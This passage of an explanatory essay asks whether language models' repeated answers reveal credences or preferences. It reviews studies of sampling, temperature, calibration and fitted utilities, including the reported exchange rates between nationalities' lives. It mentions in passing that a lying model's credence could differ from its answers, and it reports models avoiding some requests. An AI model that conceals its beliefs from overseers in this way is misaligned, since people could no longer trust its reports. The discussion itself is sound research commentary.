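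The Assistant character may also leak into assigned personas. *Many Are My Names* (2026) examined a Gemma model while it played four other characters. An internal feature linked to being an artificial system was active in 47 to 99 per cent of samples, depending on the character. A researcher who tells an assistant to answer as a retired farmer may therefore get a mixture of the farmer and the Assistant. This could be one reason simulated survey respondents resemble real people so poorly.

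In its summary *The persona selection model*, Anthropic says it is confident that the account describes an important part of how current assistants behave. It is less sure that this will remain true, because characters come from pre-training and developers are making post-training longer and more intensive.

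## Whether the share of answers is a degree of belief

Suppose an assistant answers the question "Is *Middlemarch* the greatest novel ever written?" in 100 separate runs at a temperature of 1, and says "yes" 60 times and "no" 40 times. (These numbers, and the others about novels below, are invented.) Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence and measure it from 0, for certainty that a claim is false, to 1, for certainty that it is true. The assistant's answers fit at least four descriptions of the model, and only one of them involves a credence of 0.6, which would mean the model is 60 per cent sure that *Middlemarch* is the greatest novel.

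### Four readings of the same count

If 60 per cent of the relevant passages in the training text favour *Middlemarch*, the model may name it in 60 per cent of its answers without having any view of its own. Alternatively, the model may name it that often because it has a credence of 0.6 that the claim is true.

The model may also have only a weak preference, or none, and say "yes" slightly more often because the prompt forces a choice. If its choices followed the formula that developers use for raters, a 60/40 split would mean that the values of the two answers differed by only ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A difference of 3 would give a split of about 95/5.

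Finally, the model may be unsure which character to write as. If 60 per cent of the probability belongs to characters who firmly say yes and 40 per cent to characters who firmly say no, then no character is 60 per cent sure of anything. (This is less likely for an assistant if the persona selection model is right that post-training settles on one main character.)

One way to tell these readings apart is to ask the model, in new runs, how likely the claim is. A model with a credence of 0.6 should mostly give figures near 60, while a model that is unsure of its character should give two clusters of figures, perhaps around 95 and around 10. Those answers would average about 61, so a researcher who reported only the average would miss the difference.

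Another test is to ask whether some other novel is greater. A model with a credence of 0.6 should answer "yes" about 40 times in 100. A model that has no preference but tends to answer "yes" to any question might do so 60 times again.

| Reading | Percentages in new runs | "Yes" to the reversed question | What should change the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers divide 60/40 | Whatever figures writers tend to give | About 40% | A different mix of training text |
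| Credence of 0.6 | Mostly near 60 | About 40% | Good arguments about the novel |
| Weak preference or none | Near 50, or unstable | Possibly 60% again | Trivial changes of wording |
| Unsure of the character | Two clusters, high and low | About 40% | Clues about who is speaking |

The readings can overlap. The share could follow the training text and still be a degree of belief, since people also form degrees of belief from what others have written. Different readings may also fit different questions. GPT-3.5 reversed its answers to 23 of 62 political statements when the opening question changed slightly, which suggests weak preferences on those 23 but doesn't show what produced its answers to the other 39.

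### Keeling and Street's argument

Many researchers treat how often a model repeats an answer as a measure of its confidence. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) examines this practice in three steps.

They argue first that researchers mean such claims literally. The claim that a model is 95 per cent confident that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* is about a film and its director, whereas a next-token probability is about which word follows which, so the claim is not shorthand for one. Many researchers also say that they want honest models, which report their own confidence accurately, and they distinguish these from models that merely imitate a careful person. That distinction makes sense only if there is a real confidence to report, which suggests that these researchers mean more than that the number is useful to users.

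Models may not have credences at all. Keeling and Street use "credence" to mean a real mental state, of the same kind that people have, that helps to cause behaviour. A model's own reports are poor evidence of such a state, because training teaches it to imitate people who have credences. An ability that credences explain best would be better evidence. For example, a model can move through a simulated space using typed commands and then describe the layout, perhaps because it has degrees of confidence about where things are. But patterns it has learned from language might explain this equally well.

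Researchers have also trained small programs called probes to predict, from a model's internal activity, whether a sentence is true. The probes do better than chance, so the activity contains information about truth. Keeling and Street point out that this information need not amount to belief, since a probe could also succeed by detecting desires that happened to correlate with the truth. The probes' success also does not show that the model represents degrees of confidence. Keeling and Street conclude that language models plausibly have degrees of belief, but the evidence is inconclusive.

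Even if models have credences, the usual ways of measuring them may fail. If a researcher asks a model for its confidence, the answer is sampled at random, so it may be 75 per cent in one run and 90 in the next. This is a good objection to relying on one report but a weaker one to averaging many, which Keeling and Street treat as a form of repeated answering. But repeated answers depend on the temperature and cut-offs someone chose. Token probabilities avoid the random sampling, but they apply to tokens, whereas a credence applies to a proposition, which is what a sentence claims regardless of its wording.

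Keeling and Street think that a researcher could choose neutral settings for sampling repeated answers, but that nobody has explained why the shares of answers would then match the credences. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, use the term "sampling faithfulness" for the assumption that the answer distribution equals the credences. They note that studies based on repeated answers usually make this assumption without stating it.

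Treating the share of answers as a degree of belief is a strong assumption, because a person with a credence of 0.6 in "yes" would not normally say "yes" only 60 per cent of the time. Someone who wants to be right as often as possible, and thinks "yes" has a 60 per cent chance of being correct, should say "yes" every time. That person would expect to be right 60 per cent of the time, while someone who says "yes" in 60 runs and "no" in 40 at random would expect to be right 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A model that answers "yes" in all 100 runs could therefore have the same credence as one that divides 60/40.

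### From tokens to propositions

To turn token probabilities into a credence, a researcher has to decide which tokens count as agreement. The table gives invented probabilities for how the reply to the question about *Middlemarch* begins.

| Start of the reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.30 |
| Other ways of agreeing, such as "Absolutely" | 0.06 |
| "No" | 0.20 |
| Other ways of disagreeing, such as "Hardly" | 0.04 |
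| "Probably" | 0.15 |
| A refusal, or a survey of critics' opinions | 0.25 |

Keeling and Street consider three rules. The simplest takes the probability of "Yes" as the credence, which gives 0.30 but leaves out the other ways of agreeing. The second adds the probabilities of those other ways, which gives 0.36. But agreement and disagreement total only 0.60, because the model may also begin its answer in other ways. The third rule therefore divides the probability of agreeing by the total for agreeing and disagreeing, which gives 0.36 / 0.60, or 0.60.

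Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, arrive at the same rule and defend it. They start from the idea that a model assents to a proposition $p$ if it is likely to continue the question "Is it the case that $p$?" with "yes". They then add up all the replies that express agreement, including longer ones such as "I couldn't agree more", to get an assent probability $as(p)$. The dissent probability $ds(p)$ is the same sum for replies that disagree. The model's credence is

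$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

Keeling and Street reject the third rule because it leaves out replies such as "probably", which also express an attitude to the claim. Counting "probably" as agreement would raise the credence in the example from 0.60 to 0.68 (0.51 / 0.75). But "probably" expresses less confidence than "yes", and there is no obvious way to combine the strength of the word with the probability that the model uses it.

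Hofweber and colleagues leave such words out deliberately. A model should say "I am certain" only if its credence is high, and researchers can check this only if they measure the credence separately from the hedges. This is a good reason, but it doesn't deal with replies that avoid the question. In an earlier example, an assistant surveyed both sides of a political question in 94 per cent of runs, said "yes" in 4 per cent and "no" in 2 per cent. Their formula counts only the 6 per cent of replies that took a side, so it gives the assistant a credence of 4 / 6, or 0.67. It would be equally natural to say that the model usually suspends judgement.

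The wording of the question can also change the token probabilities. A researcher could average over many wordings, but would need a reason to think the average is closer to the model's credence than the result from any one wording.

The formula also doesn't force a model's credences in a claim and its opposite to add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues consider this an advantage, because they want the definition to apply to irrational believers too. They also accept that the formula measures only what a model reveals in its answers. If a model could lie, its credence might differ from the result.

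### Belief and truth

Hofweber and colleagues also ask whether a model's internal states are the right kind of thing to be beliefs. They assume, for the sake of argument, that some of these states represent the world, but imagination does that too. It would be a mistake to believe that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you are not, but not to imagine it. Many philosophers express this difference by saying that belief aims at truth.

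Pre-training instead gives a model's internal states the aim of helping to predict text. If many writers repeat a falsehood, a state works properly when it helps the model predict that falsehood. Even an accurate internal picture of the world would be only a means to better prediction. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a model with only ordinary pre-training has no beliefs.

They think post-training can change this. If raters reward truthful replies, training selects internal states partly because they contribute to truthfulness, so those states may come to aim at truth. A camera feed, or training text that developers chose for its accuracy, might have a similar effect. They concede that raters can reward only what the raters believe to be true, so the connection between reward and truth may not be close enough.

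By this argument, post-training may not give an assistant a belief about which novel is the greatest, even if it gives the assistant beliefs about facts. A rater can reward a correct date because it is correct, but can reward the choice of *Middlemarch* only because they like the choice or the way the model argues for it.

### The temperature problem

Suppose that "yes" and "no" are single tokens, and that the model outputs "yes" 60 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the program squares both probabilities and rescales them, so the share rises to 0.36 / 0.52, or 69 per cent. At 2, the share is 55 per cent, and under greedy decoding it is 100 per cent.

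The model's parameters are the same in all four cases. If the share were the model's credence, a developer could make the model more certain about *Middlemarch* by changing a setting in a separate program. Keeling and Street argue that a credence should be part of the model itself, so a number that depends on an outside setting is a distorted measure of the credence.

The most probable token stays the most probable at every temperature, so the model still leans towards "yes" even if the figure of 60 changes. When answers take several tokens, however, temperature can change which answer is more probable. In an earlier example, lowering the temperature made *The Great Gatsby* overtake *Middlemarch*.

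Keeling and Street consider the reply that a temperature of 1 is special. Pre-training normally scores a model's predictions at that temperature, so the probabilities at that setting are the ones the model learned. Keeling and Street also suggest sampling with no cut-off, for the same reason.

The reply works well for a base model. If 60 per cent of the relevant passages say "yes", a prediction of 60 per cent has an average loss of 0.673 nats, compared with 0.692 for the 69 per cent produced by a temperature of 0.5. But the loss measures how well the model predicts text. An exit pollster may be right to expect that 60 per cent of voters chose a candidate without having a credence of 0.6 that the candidate is better. The argument for a temperature of 1 therefore supports the reading about writers, and a further argument is needed to show that the share is a credence.

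The reply is even weaker after post-training. Training on example answers uses the same loss, but the model now learns to match frequencies in the developer's examples. Reward training doesn't score the model on matching frequencies.

If raters prefer familiar text, reward training can also sharpen the probabilities, as lowering the temperature does. If the effect is the same as lowering the temperature to 0.5, a model that said "yes" 60 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 will say it 69 per cent of the time at that temperature after reward training, so keeping the temperature at 1 no longer avoids the distortion.

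A temperature of 1 is still a sensible convention, because the sampling program then leaves the tuned model's probabilities unchanged and researchers can compare their results. But it no longer gives them a reason to treat the share of answers as a degree of belief.

### Why calibration cannot settle questions of taste

For factual questions, researchers can test whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is calibrated, the answers it gives with 60 per cent confidence, for example, are correct 60 per cent of the time. Matta and colleagues tested a Qwen reasoning model on 1,500 short factual questions, running each question 16 times at a temperature of 0.5. They measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed, by the percentage it stated, and by the probability it gave to "true" when asked to check its answer.

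| Measure of confidence | Calibration error (0 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| Share of runs that agreed | 0.251 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.700 |
| Stated percentage | 0.778 |

Repeated answers gave by far the best result, though still a poor one. The other two measures gave values close to certainty for almost every answer. The three measures differ too much on the same answers to all be accurate readings of one credence. Stated percentages may do better in other settings. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that, in the best models, a single stated percentage had over 90 per cent of the predictive value of a belief estimated from many responses. Calibration can also change with training. Matta and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after reward training than before.

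Researchers can't run such a test on a question about the greatest novel, because nobody has a list of correct answers. They could compare the model's 60 per cent with a poll of critics, but a close match would show only that the model predicts critics' choices well.

Good calibration on facts would not justify trusting the shares on matters of taste either. Suppose a model gets 70 per cent of a test right and reports 70 per cent confidence in every answer. It is perfectly calibrated on the test as a whole, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, and is far too high on the questions it got wrong. Matta and colleagues stress that calibration always depends on the set of questions. Since it can fail on a subset of the same test, we have even less reason to expect it to hold on questions of another kind.

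A degree of belief is about whether a claim is true, and it isn't clear that claims about taste can be true. If there is a fact about which novel is greatest, a model could be 60 per cent sure of its answer, although nobody could check it. If there is no such fact, a 60/40 split between two novels is easier to understand as a weak preference, which doesn't require a correct answer.

### How people answer survey questions

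People's answers vary too, and few would conclude that people have no opinions. Zaller and Feldman's *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992) reviews interviews in which Americans answered the same questions six months apart. Only about half gave the same answer both times, and about 30 per cent would have done so by chance. Earlier questions also affected people's answers. In a Cold War experiment, 37 per cent of people were willing to let communist reporters work in the United States, compared with 73 per cent of those who were first asked whether American reporters should be allowed in Russia.

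Unstable survey answers had two standard explanations. Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many people had no real opinion and chose almost at random to please the interviewer. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that people had stable attitudes, but vague survey questions measured them badly.

Zaller and Feldman proposed a third explanation. Most people hold a mixture of considerations that favour different sides of an issue. They answer by averaging the ones that come to mind, which are more likely to be ones they have thought about recently. One teacher cared about both school funding and the size of government. In May the teacher wanted higher government spending because schools needed money, and in June the teacher wanted cuts because government was too big.

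Zaller and Feldman tested the theory with a 1987 survey in which 457 people were interviewed in May and 360 of them again in June. Half the people had to say what came to mind before they answered. Over the two interviews, about three-quarters of this group showed some conflict or ambivalence on each of three issues. Among people who explained their answers only afterwards, the figure was between 36 and 48 per cent. Their remarks also tended to agree with their answers, although Zaller and Feldman acknowledge that this doesn't prove the thoughts caused the answers.

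A simple example shows what the theory implies about shares. Suppose a reader has three considerations in favour of *Middlemarch* and two against. If just one comes to mind, and all are equally likely, she says "yes" 60 per cent of the time. If three come to mind and she follows the majority, she says "yes" 70 per cent of the time. If she thinks of all five, she always says "yes". Her considerations are the same throughout, so the share of her answers is no more a direct measure of her attitude than a model's is. (Real people may not be so tidy. Zaller and Feldman expected extra thought to make answers steadier, but their data did not confirm it.)

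Varied answers therefore don't show that a person or a model lacks an attitude. But the answers may vary for different reasons in people and in models. In Zaller and Feldman's theory, chance affects which considerations a person remembers, and the person then forms a judgement from them. When a model answers without reasoning first, the only difference between a run that ends in "yes" and one that ends in "no" is the random draw, so the considerations can be the same in both. Models are more like people when they reason before answering, because they can then produce different considerations in different runs and base their answers on them.

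Asking a model for its reasons is also less informative than asking a person, because the reasons it gives after answering tend to fit whichever answer it sampled. People rationalise too, but they may remember some of the thoughts that led to their answer.

Finally, a person who answers a survey twice has a memory and a life that continue between the interviews. It is less clear who gives a model's 100 answers. In the abstract for the Simons Foundation seminar *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. On this view, 100 separate runs are more like a poll of 100 short-lived respondents, so the 60 per cent describes the group, and no single respondent need have a credence of 0.6.

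### Interpretationism and its critics

Whether any of this amounts to belief depends partly on what a belief is. According to interpretationism, a view associated with Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, a system has a belief if the right way to interpret its behaviour in its environment is to attribute that belief to it. What the system is made of and how it works inside matter only insofar as they affect its behaviour.

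In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel defends a broader family of views that includes this one. He compares belief to personality. An extravert is someone who tends to act and react in certain ways, whatever brain structure is responsible. We want to know what a friend believes because we care what she would do, feel and conclude. If we met aliens who behaved and felt exactly as believers do but had very different brains, and we refused to call their states beliefs, we would only have to invent another word for what they share with us.

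An interpretationist would assign a credence by considering the 60 "yes" answers along with other evidence, such as whether the model recommends *Middlemarch* to someone who wants one great book, defends it against objections, and becomes less favourable when given a good argument. If all this fits a mild conviction, then on this view the model has one. This approach needs no formula linking particular tokens to a proposition. It also makes the temperature problem less strange, but has the drawback that the belief would belong to the model and its sampling settings together.

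Schwitzgebel thinks that full belief also involves conscious experience, such as a feeling of surprise when things turn out otherwise. Because it may be impossible to settle whether an AI system is conscious, he suggests the term "belief*" for a state that involves the right behaviour, regardless of experience. Chalmers's term "quasi-belief" serves a similar purpose. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that such terms can apply too easily. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could be said to have a quasi-desire to learn about its user. An interpretationist can answer that ELIZA's behaviour stops fitting that description after a few unusual questions. But this answer implies that ELIZA differs from a modern model only in degree, which Congdon doubts.

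A sceptic can ask what a credence would add, since the logits and the random draw already explain why "yes" came up 60 times. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns that words such as "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see language models as more human than they are. A source can also be informative without believing anything. Hofweber and colleagues point out, for example, that we can learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow.

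The sceptic can also explain why a model would seem to have beliefs even if it had none. It learned to continue text written by people who have beliefs. Belief is usually the best explanation when a stranger defends a novel, but imitation is also a good explanation when a model does, and we may not be able to tell from the behaviour alone which is right.

Interpretationists can reply that explaining behaviour by its mechanism doesn't rule out explaining it by belief. A complete account of the neurons behind a critic's praise for *Middlemarch* would not show that she doesn't believe what she says. In their view, a system that successfully imitates a believer across enough situations has beliefs. The sceptic's explanation remains strongest where there is little behaviour to interpret, and 100 one-word answers to one question are very little evidence.

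*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) looks for richer evidence by examining whether a model's outputs are stable enough that pursuing goals is the best explanation for them. It finds that models' behaviour in games suggests the kind of planning that beliefs and desires require, but that the data are not decisive.

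## Whether a model's answers are coherent enough to count as beliefs or preferences

Consistent answers to different questions that should depend on the same attitude are better evidence of belief than one answer repeated many times. Someone who thinks rain is 70 per cent likely will probably take an umbrella, put off a picnic and turn down an even bet on dry weather. A friend who knows about the first two choices can guess the third, because the same degree of belief explains all three.

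Researchers apply the same test to language models. They infer one hidden number from some of a model's answers and check how well it predicts the others. The number may stand for a degree of belief or the value the model places on an outcome. If the answers are unrelated, the predictions fail.

### Predicting decisions from a hidden belief

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026), Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder ran this test on nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They ask only whether the idea of belief helps an observer predict what a model will do, and leave open whether interpretationists are right about what belief is.

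The study used three kinds of problem, with 500 cases of each. In the first, the model read a patient's profile from a US health survey and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read a transcript of the party game Werewolf and judged whether a particular player was a werewolf. In this game, some players are secretly werewolves and the others try to identify them. In the third, the model read about a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

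The researchers asked the model 16 questions about each case, sampling at a temperature of 1, and the model gave its reasoning before each answer. One question asked for a numerical probability, and two asked the model to pick one of five levels of likelihood. The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

Twelve of these decisions came in matched sets of three. In one set, the first prompt was an instruction to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least a third. The second described missing a case as twice as bad as an unnecessary test. The third offered a bet that won two points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. Someone who wants the best average result should switch from "no" to "yes" at a probability of one third in all three.

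Smolin and Wilder assume that each case has a hidden degree of belief, $z$, between 0 and 1. The probabilities that the model states scatter around $z$, and its decisions follow this rule:

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{yes})}{1 - P(\text{yes})} = \alpha + \beta \ln \frac{z}{1 - z}$$

The left side is the log odds of a "yes", and the fraction on the right is the belief expressed as odds. Each question has its own $\alpha$, which sets how readily the model answers "yes", and its own $\beta$, which sets how strongly the answer depends on the belief. Because $\beta$ must be positive, a higher belief always makes "yes" more likely.

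Suppose $\alpha$ is 2.2 and $\beta$ is 2 (invented values). The model then answers "yes" 10 per cent of the time when $z$ is 0.1, 50 per cent when it is 0.25, and 90 per cent when it is 0.5. If both values were ten times as large, the model would switch almost completely from "no" to "yes" as $z$ passed 0.25.

The researchers estimated these values from most of the cases and kept a fifth for testing. For each test case, they inferred $z$ from the three probability statements and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then inferred $z$ from the decisions and used it to predict the probability statements. They measured success partly with the concordance index, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

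The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their answers. Less capable models did much worse. Their decisions rose only loosely with $z$, while the strongest models' decisions switched at a nearly fixed value of $z$. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably change the predictions, which suggests one was enough.

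A harder version of the test estimated the values without using one of the three types of decision, or one of the three kinds of problem. For the best models, the predictions still explained roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. An observer could therefore predict which bets such a model would accept without having seen it respond to one. For weaker models, the predictions were much less accurate than in the original test.

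Weaker models also treated equivalent decisions differently, often needing a higher $z$ to accept a bet than to follow a stated threshold. This difference had largely disappeared in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder still think it useful to say that the weaker models have degrees of belief, because their decisions varied with $z$ under every framing, even if the models did not translate $z$ into the right action.

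A sceptic could accept all of these results, as Smolin and Wilder acknowledge. A model that worked out each answer afresh from a patient's age and medical history could also give 16 answers that fit together, without storing anything that deserves to be called a belief. The experiment cannot settle the dispute between sceptics and interpretationists, but it counts against the simpler view that a capable model's answers are unrelated reactions to prompts.

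### Beliefs that form during a run

The researchers also used Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 to test whether separate runs of a model share a belief. They used 30 cases of each kind. For each case, a model wrote five separate chains of reasoning without being told to settle on a number. It then continued each chain five times, giving a probability each time.

They measured the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variance in the 25 answers to a case that comes from differences between the chains. In an invented example, half of the chains lead to answers around 50 per cent and half to answers around 70 per cent, so each group is 10 points from the overall average. If answers that follow the same chain also have a standard deviation of 10 points, the variance is 100 between chains and 100 within them, and the intraclass correlation is 0.5.

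The actual figure was also typically about 0.5, so roughly half of the variation came from the runs reasoning their way to different conclusions, and half arose after the reasoning. Answers from another run usually helped predict a decision, but answers from the same run generally predicted it better.

This gives some support for comparing 100 runs to a poll of 100 respondents, although all the runs share the same training.

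The results bear only indirectly on questions of taste, because every question in the study has a true answer, such as whether a patient has kidney disease. The matched decisions depend on this, since a bet can't be settled or an error identified without a correct answer. Researchers who study taste and values therefore usually look for preferences rather than beliefs.

### From choices to strength of preference

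*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) tested 23 models on 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. Each prompt described two outcomes and asked the model which it would prefer, with only "A" or "B" allowed as an answer. The researchers repeated each question with the outcomes in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

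They converted these shares into strengths of preference with a model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that each option has a utility, a number for how much the chooser values it, and that this number fluctuates from one choice to the next. The chooser picks whichever option has the higher utility at that moment. If option $x$ has an average utility of $\mu_x$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma_x$, and likewise for $y$, then

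$$P(x \text{ chosen over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the two utilities. $\Phi$ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability, using the area under a bell curve.

Suppose a model chooses *Middlemarch* over *Ulysses* 84 per cent of the time. Since $\Phi(1)$ is 0.84, the average utilities of the two novels are one standard deviation apart.

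| How often the model chooses *Middlemarch* | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.25 |
| 69% | 0.5 |
| 84% | 1 |
| 98% | 2 |

The formula also makes testable predictions. Suppose the same model chooses *Ulysses* over *Beloved* 84 per cent of the time, and all three utilities fluctuate equally. *Middlemarch* should then be two standard deviations ahead of *Beloved*, and the model should choose it over *Beloved* about 98 per cent of the time. If it does so only 60 per cent of the time, these utilities do not describe its choices.

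Testing many options takes a lot of requests. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) compared 144 scenarios in all 10,296 possible pairs, ten times each, or 102,960 requests at a temperature of 1. Ten repeats give only a rough estimate of how often the model chooses one option over the other. A model that would choose an option 84 per cent of the time in the long run has more than a one-in-six chance of choosing it all ten times, so comparisons with other options are also needed to estimate how strongly the model prefers one option to the other.

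The gap also depends on the temperature. If "A" and "B" are single tokens, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises an 84 per cent preference to about 97 per cent and widens the gap from 1 to 1.8 standard deviations.

### What Utility Engineering found, and the objections

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities described larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. They also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers outcome A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in 25 per cent of sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1 per cent. Larger models also had stronger preferences, and the value they placed on a gamble was closer to the average value of its possible results. The researchers concluded that models develop value systems as they get larger.

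Low rates of cycling are weak evidence that a model has values. A model that always chose the outcome with the longer description would never produce a cycle, and its choices would be perfectly predictable, but it would not have values in any meaningful sense. The accuracy measure is also coarse, because it checks only whether a prediction identifies the option the model chose more often. Predicting that the model will choose an option 51 per cent of the time counts as correct even if it chooses that option 99 per cent of the time. Stronger preferences in post-trained models could also partly reflect a general narrowing of their answers, which leads them to favour particular numbers even when asked for random ones.

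Another result is more persuasive because it comes from a different question format. The researchers asked open questions, such as which painting from a Boston museum the model would save from a fire, and compared each reply with the fitted utilities. The largest models named the option with the highest utility in more than 60 per cent of replies. With many paintings to choose from, chance would produce far fewer matches, although a sizeable minority of replies named something else.

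Critics have also objected that the prompts force a choice. The Thurstone model can handle part of this problem. If a language model has no preference and always answers "A", presenting the options in both orders gives each one half of the choices, so the Thurstone model estimates a gap of zero between them. But this doesn't show whether the language model would pick a neutral option if offered one, as GPT-4o did when Khan and colleagues added one to their comparisons of human lives.

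Those comparisons responded to the most widely discussed result in *Utility Engineering*, which was that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Nobody had to ask the model to make that trade. The researchers fitted a curve for each country that relates the utility of saving $N$ lives to the logarithm of $N$:

$$U(N) = a \ln N + b$$

The exchange rate is the ratio between the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves reach the same utility. If the curves have the same slope $a$, a difference of $d$ between their values of $b$ gives a rate of $e^{d/a}$. When $d$ is 1.15, a slope of 2 gives a rate of 1.8, but a slope of 0.5 gives a rate of 10. An extreme exchange rate can therefore come from a modest preference between countries if the model's utilities depend only weakly on the number of lives.

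The prompt also asked the model which of two "observations" about the world it preferred. That is closer to choosing between two pieces of news than to deciding whom to rescue. One critic reworded the prompt and found that GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities were much weaker.

Reasoning also seems to weaken these preferences. A commenter in the online discussion *frontier llm race sex exchange rates* quotes Mazeika as saying that reasoning before answering brings the exchange rates "much closer to 1". He suggested that the original results might show a model's quick reactions rather than its considered values. The commenter concludes that the effect disappears, but the quotation doesn't go that far. Still, a preference that shrinks when a model reasons is a poor guide to what the model would do in a serious decision, where it would probably reason first.

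### Whether models work harder for what they prefer

A model's ranking of outcomes matters more if it affects what the model does outside the questionnaire. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested for such an effect by offering preferred outcomes as rewards. They first fitted Thurstone utilities for seven models over two types of outcome: policies, and saving various numbers of lives, grouped by nationality, religion or animal species. The utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4 per cent of the choices not used in the fitting, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model and type of outcome.

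The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The prompt described the task as a competition and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each comparison paired two entries by the same model for the same task, one with an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking and the other with an outcome from the bottom third. A panel of three language models compared 8,400 pairs without seeing the outcomes.

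If models worked harder for what they preferred, the entries with the preferred outcome should have won clearly more than half of the comparisons. They won 51.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 48.7 to 53.6. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

The test could detect changes in quality when other parts of the prompt changed. The table shows how often the entry written under the first condition won, leaving out ties.

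| First condition | Second condition | First condition won |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for special effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The plea for effort shows that the models had room to improve, but even a promise to save 1,000 human lives did not produce better work than a competition with nothing at stake. Larger differences in utility did not help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays.

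Zhou and Ackerman conclude that utilities fitted to a model's choices do not identify desires that motivate it. Their result undermines the inference from a coherent ranking to a goal that the model will pursue. But a preference can exist without affecting effort. A conscientious translator may strongly prefer one charity to another and still translate equally well for both, and developers train assistants to do good work whatever the reward. A model may also treat the sponsor in the prompt as fictional, since the prompt gives it no reason to believe that anyone will fund anything.

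Models' preferences may be more evident in their advice than in their effort. Zhou and Ackerman cite an experiment by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A model that prefers *Middlemarch* might therefore recommend it more often, but not write a better essay when the prize would fund a new edition of the novel. The experiments did not include the most advanced models, so newer ones could behave differently.

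### Choosing a task and then doing it

Economists distinguish between stated preferences, what people say they would choose, and revealed preferences, which economists infer from choices people have to live with. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Revealed Preferences* that most studies of language models measure only stated preferences. They had 20 models, run at a temperature of 1, choose between two tasks and then carry out the one they chose.

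In the first experiment, a model chose between two versions of the same task, one twice as long as the other. Three tasks were tedious, such as alphabetizing words, and three were creative, such as writing crossword clues. Each model made 900 choices. For the same amount of output, the models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. A general tendency to write less cannot explain that difference. The difference was also larger in more capable models.

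The second experiment used 180 questions from the website Quora and 20 that the researchers called "leisure" questions. To create the leisure questions, they let models write about any topic, then used a language model to write questions that would lead to similar texts. Each model chose one question from each of 900 pairs. Nearly all the models favoured the leisure questions most, and the models tended to avoid requests for product recommendations and ethical judgements.

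The researchers expressed the results as Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite kinds of question was typically more than 600 points. A 600-point gap means the model would choose its favourite kind over its least favourite about 97 per cent of the time.

In the third, the models chose between professional tasks from nine sectors of the economy, in 720 pairs. Scientific and technical work came out near the top and real estate near the bottom. The models agreed with one another less than they had about the questions, with a typical correlation between two models' rankings of 0.5 to 0.6, compared with 0.79.

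The model has to do the task it chooses, so these preferences are more than hypothetical, but this requirement adds less evidence than it would with a person. A model names its choice in the first line, and the rest of its reply is likely to follow from that line, just as praise tends to follow "yes". A person who chooses to do 160 conversions from Fahrenheit to Celsius has to put up with the boredom. Nobody knows whether such a task burdens a model in a comparable way, and Wang and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences.

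The best evidence for a general preference is that the models' choices matched what they wrote when free to write anything. A labelling model classed 336 of their 400 free essays as contemplative, and the leisure questions invited similar reflection. However, a language model wrote the leisure questions, while people wrote the others. The models also preferred well-written questions, so style may partly explain why they favoured the leisure questions.

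Some choices depended heavily on which option came first. The researchers estimated this bias separately and removed it from the ratings, but they measured cycles using the raw choices. More capable models produced fewer cycles when choosing between questions, though this link weakened after the researchers excluded the models with the strongest position bias. For professional tasks, no clear link remained. Wang and colleagues also cite a comparison of stated and revealed preferences by Khurram Yamin and colleagues, which found only moderate coherence.

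### Short answers and long ones

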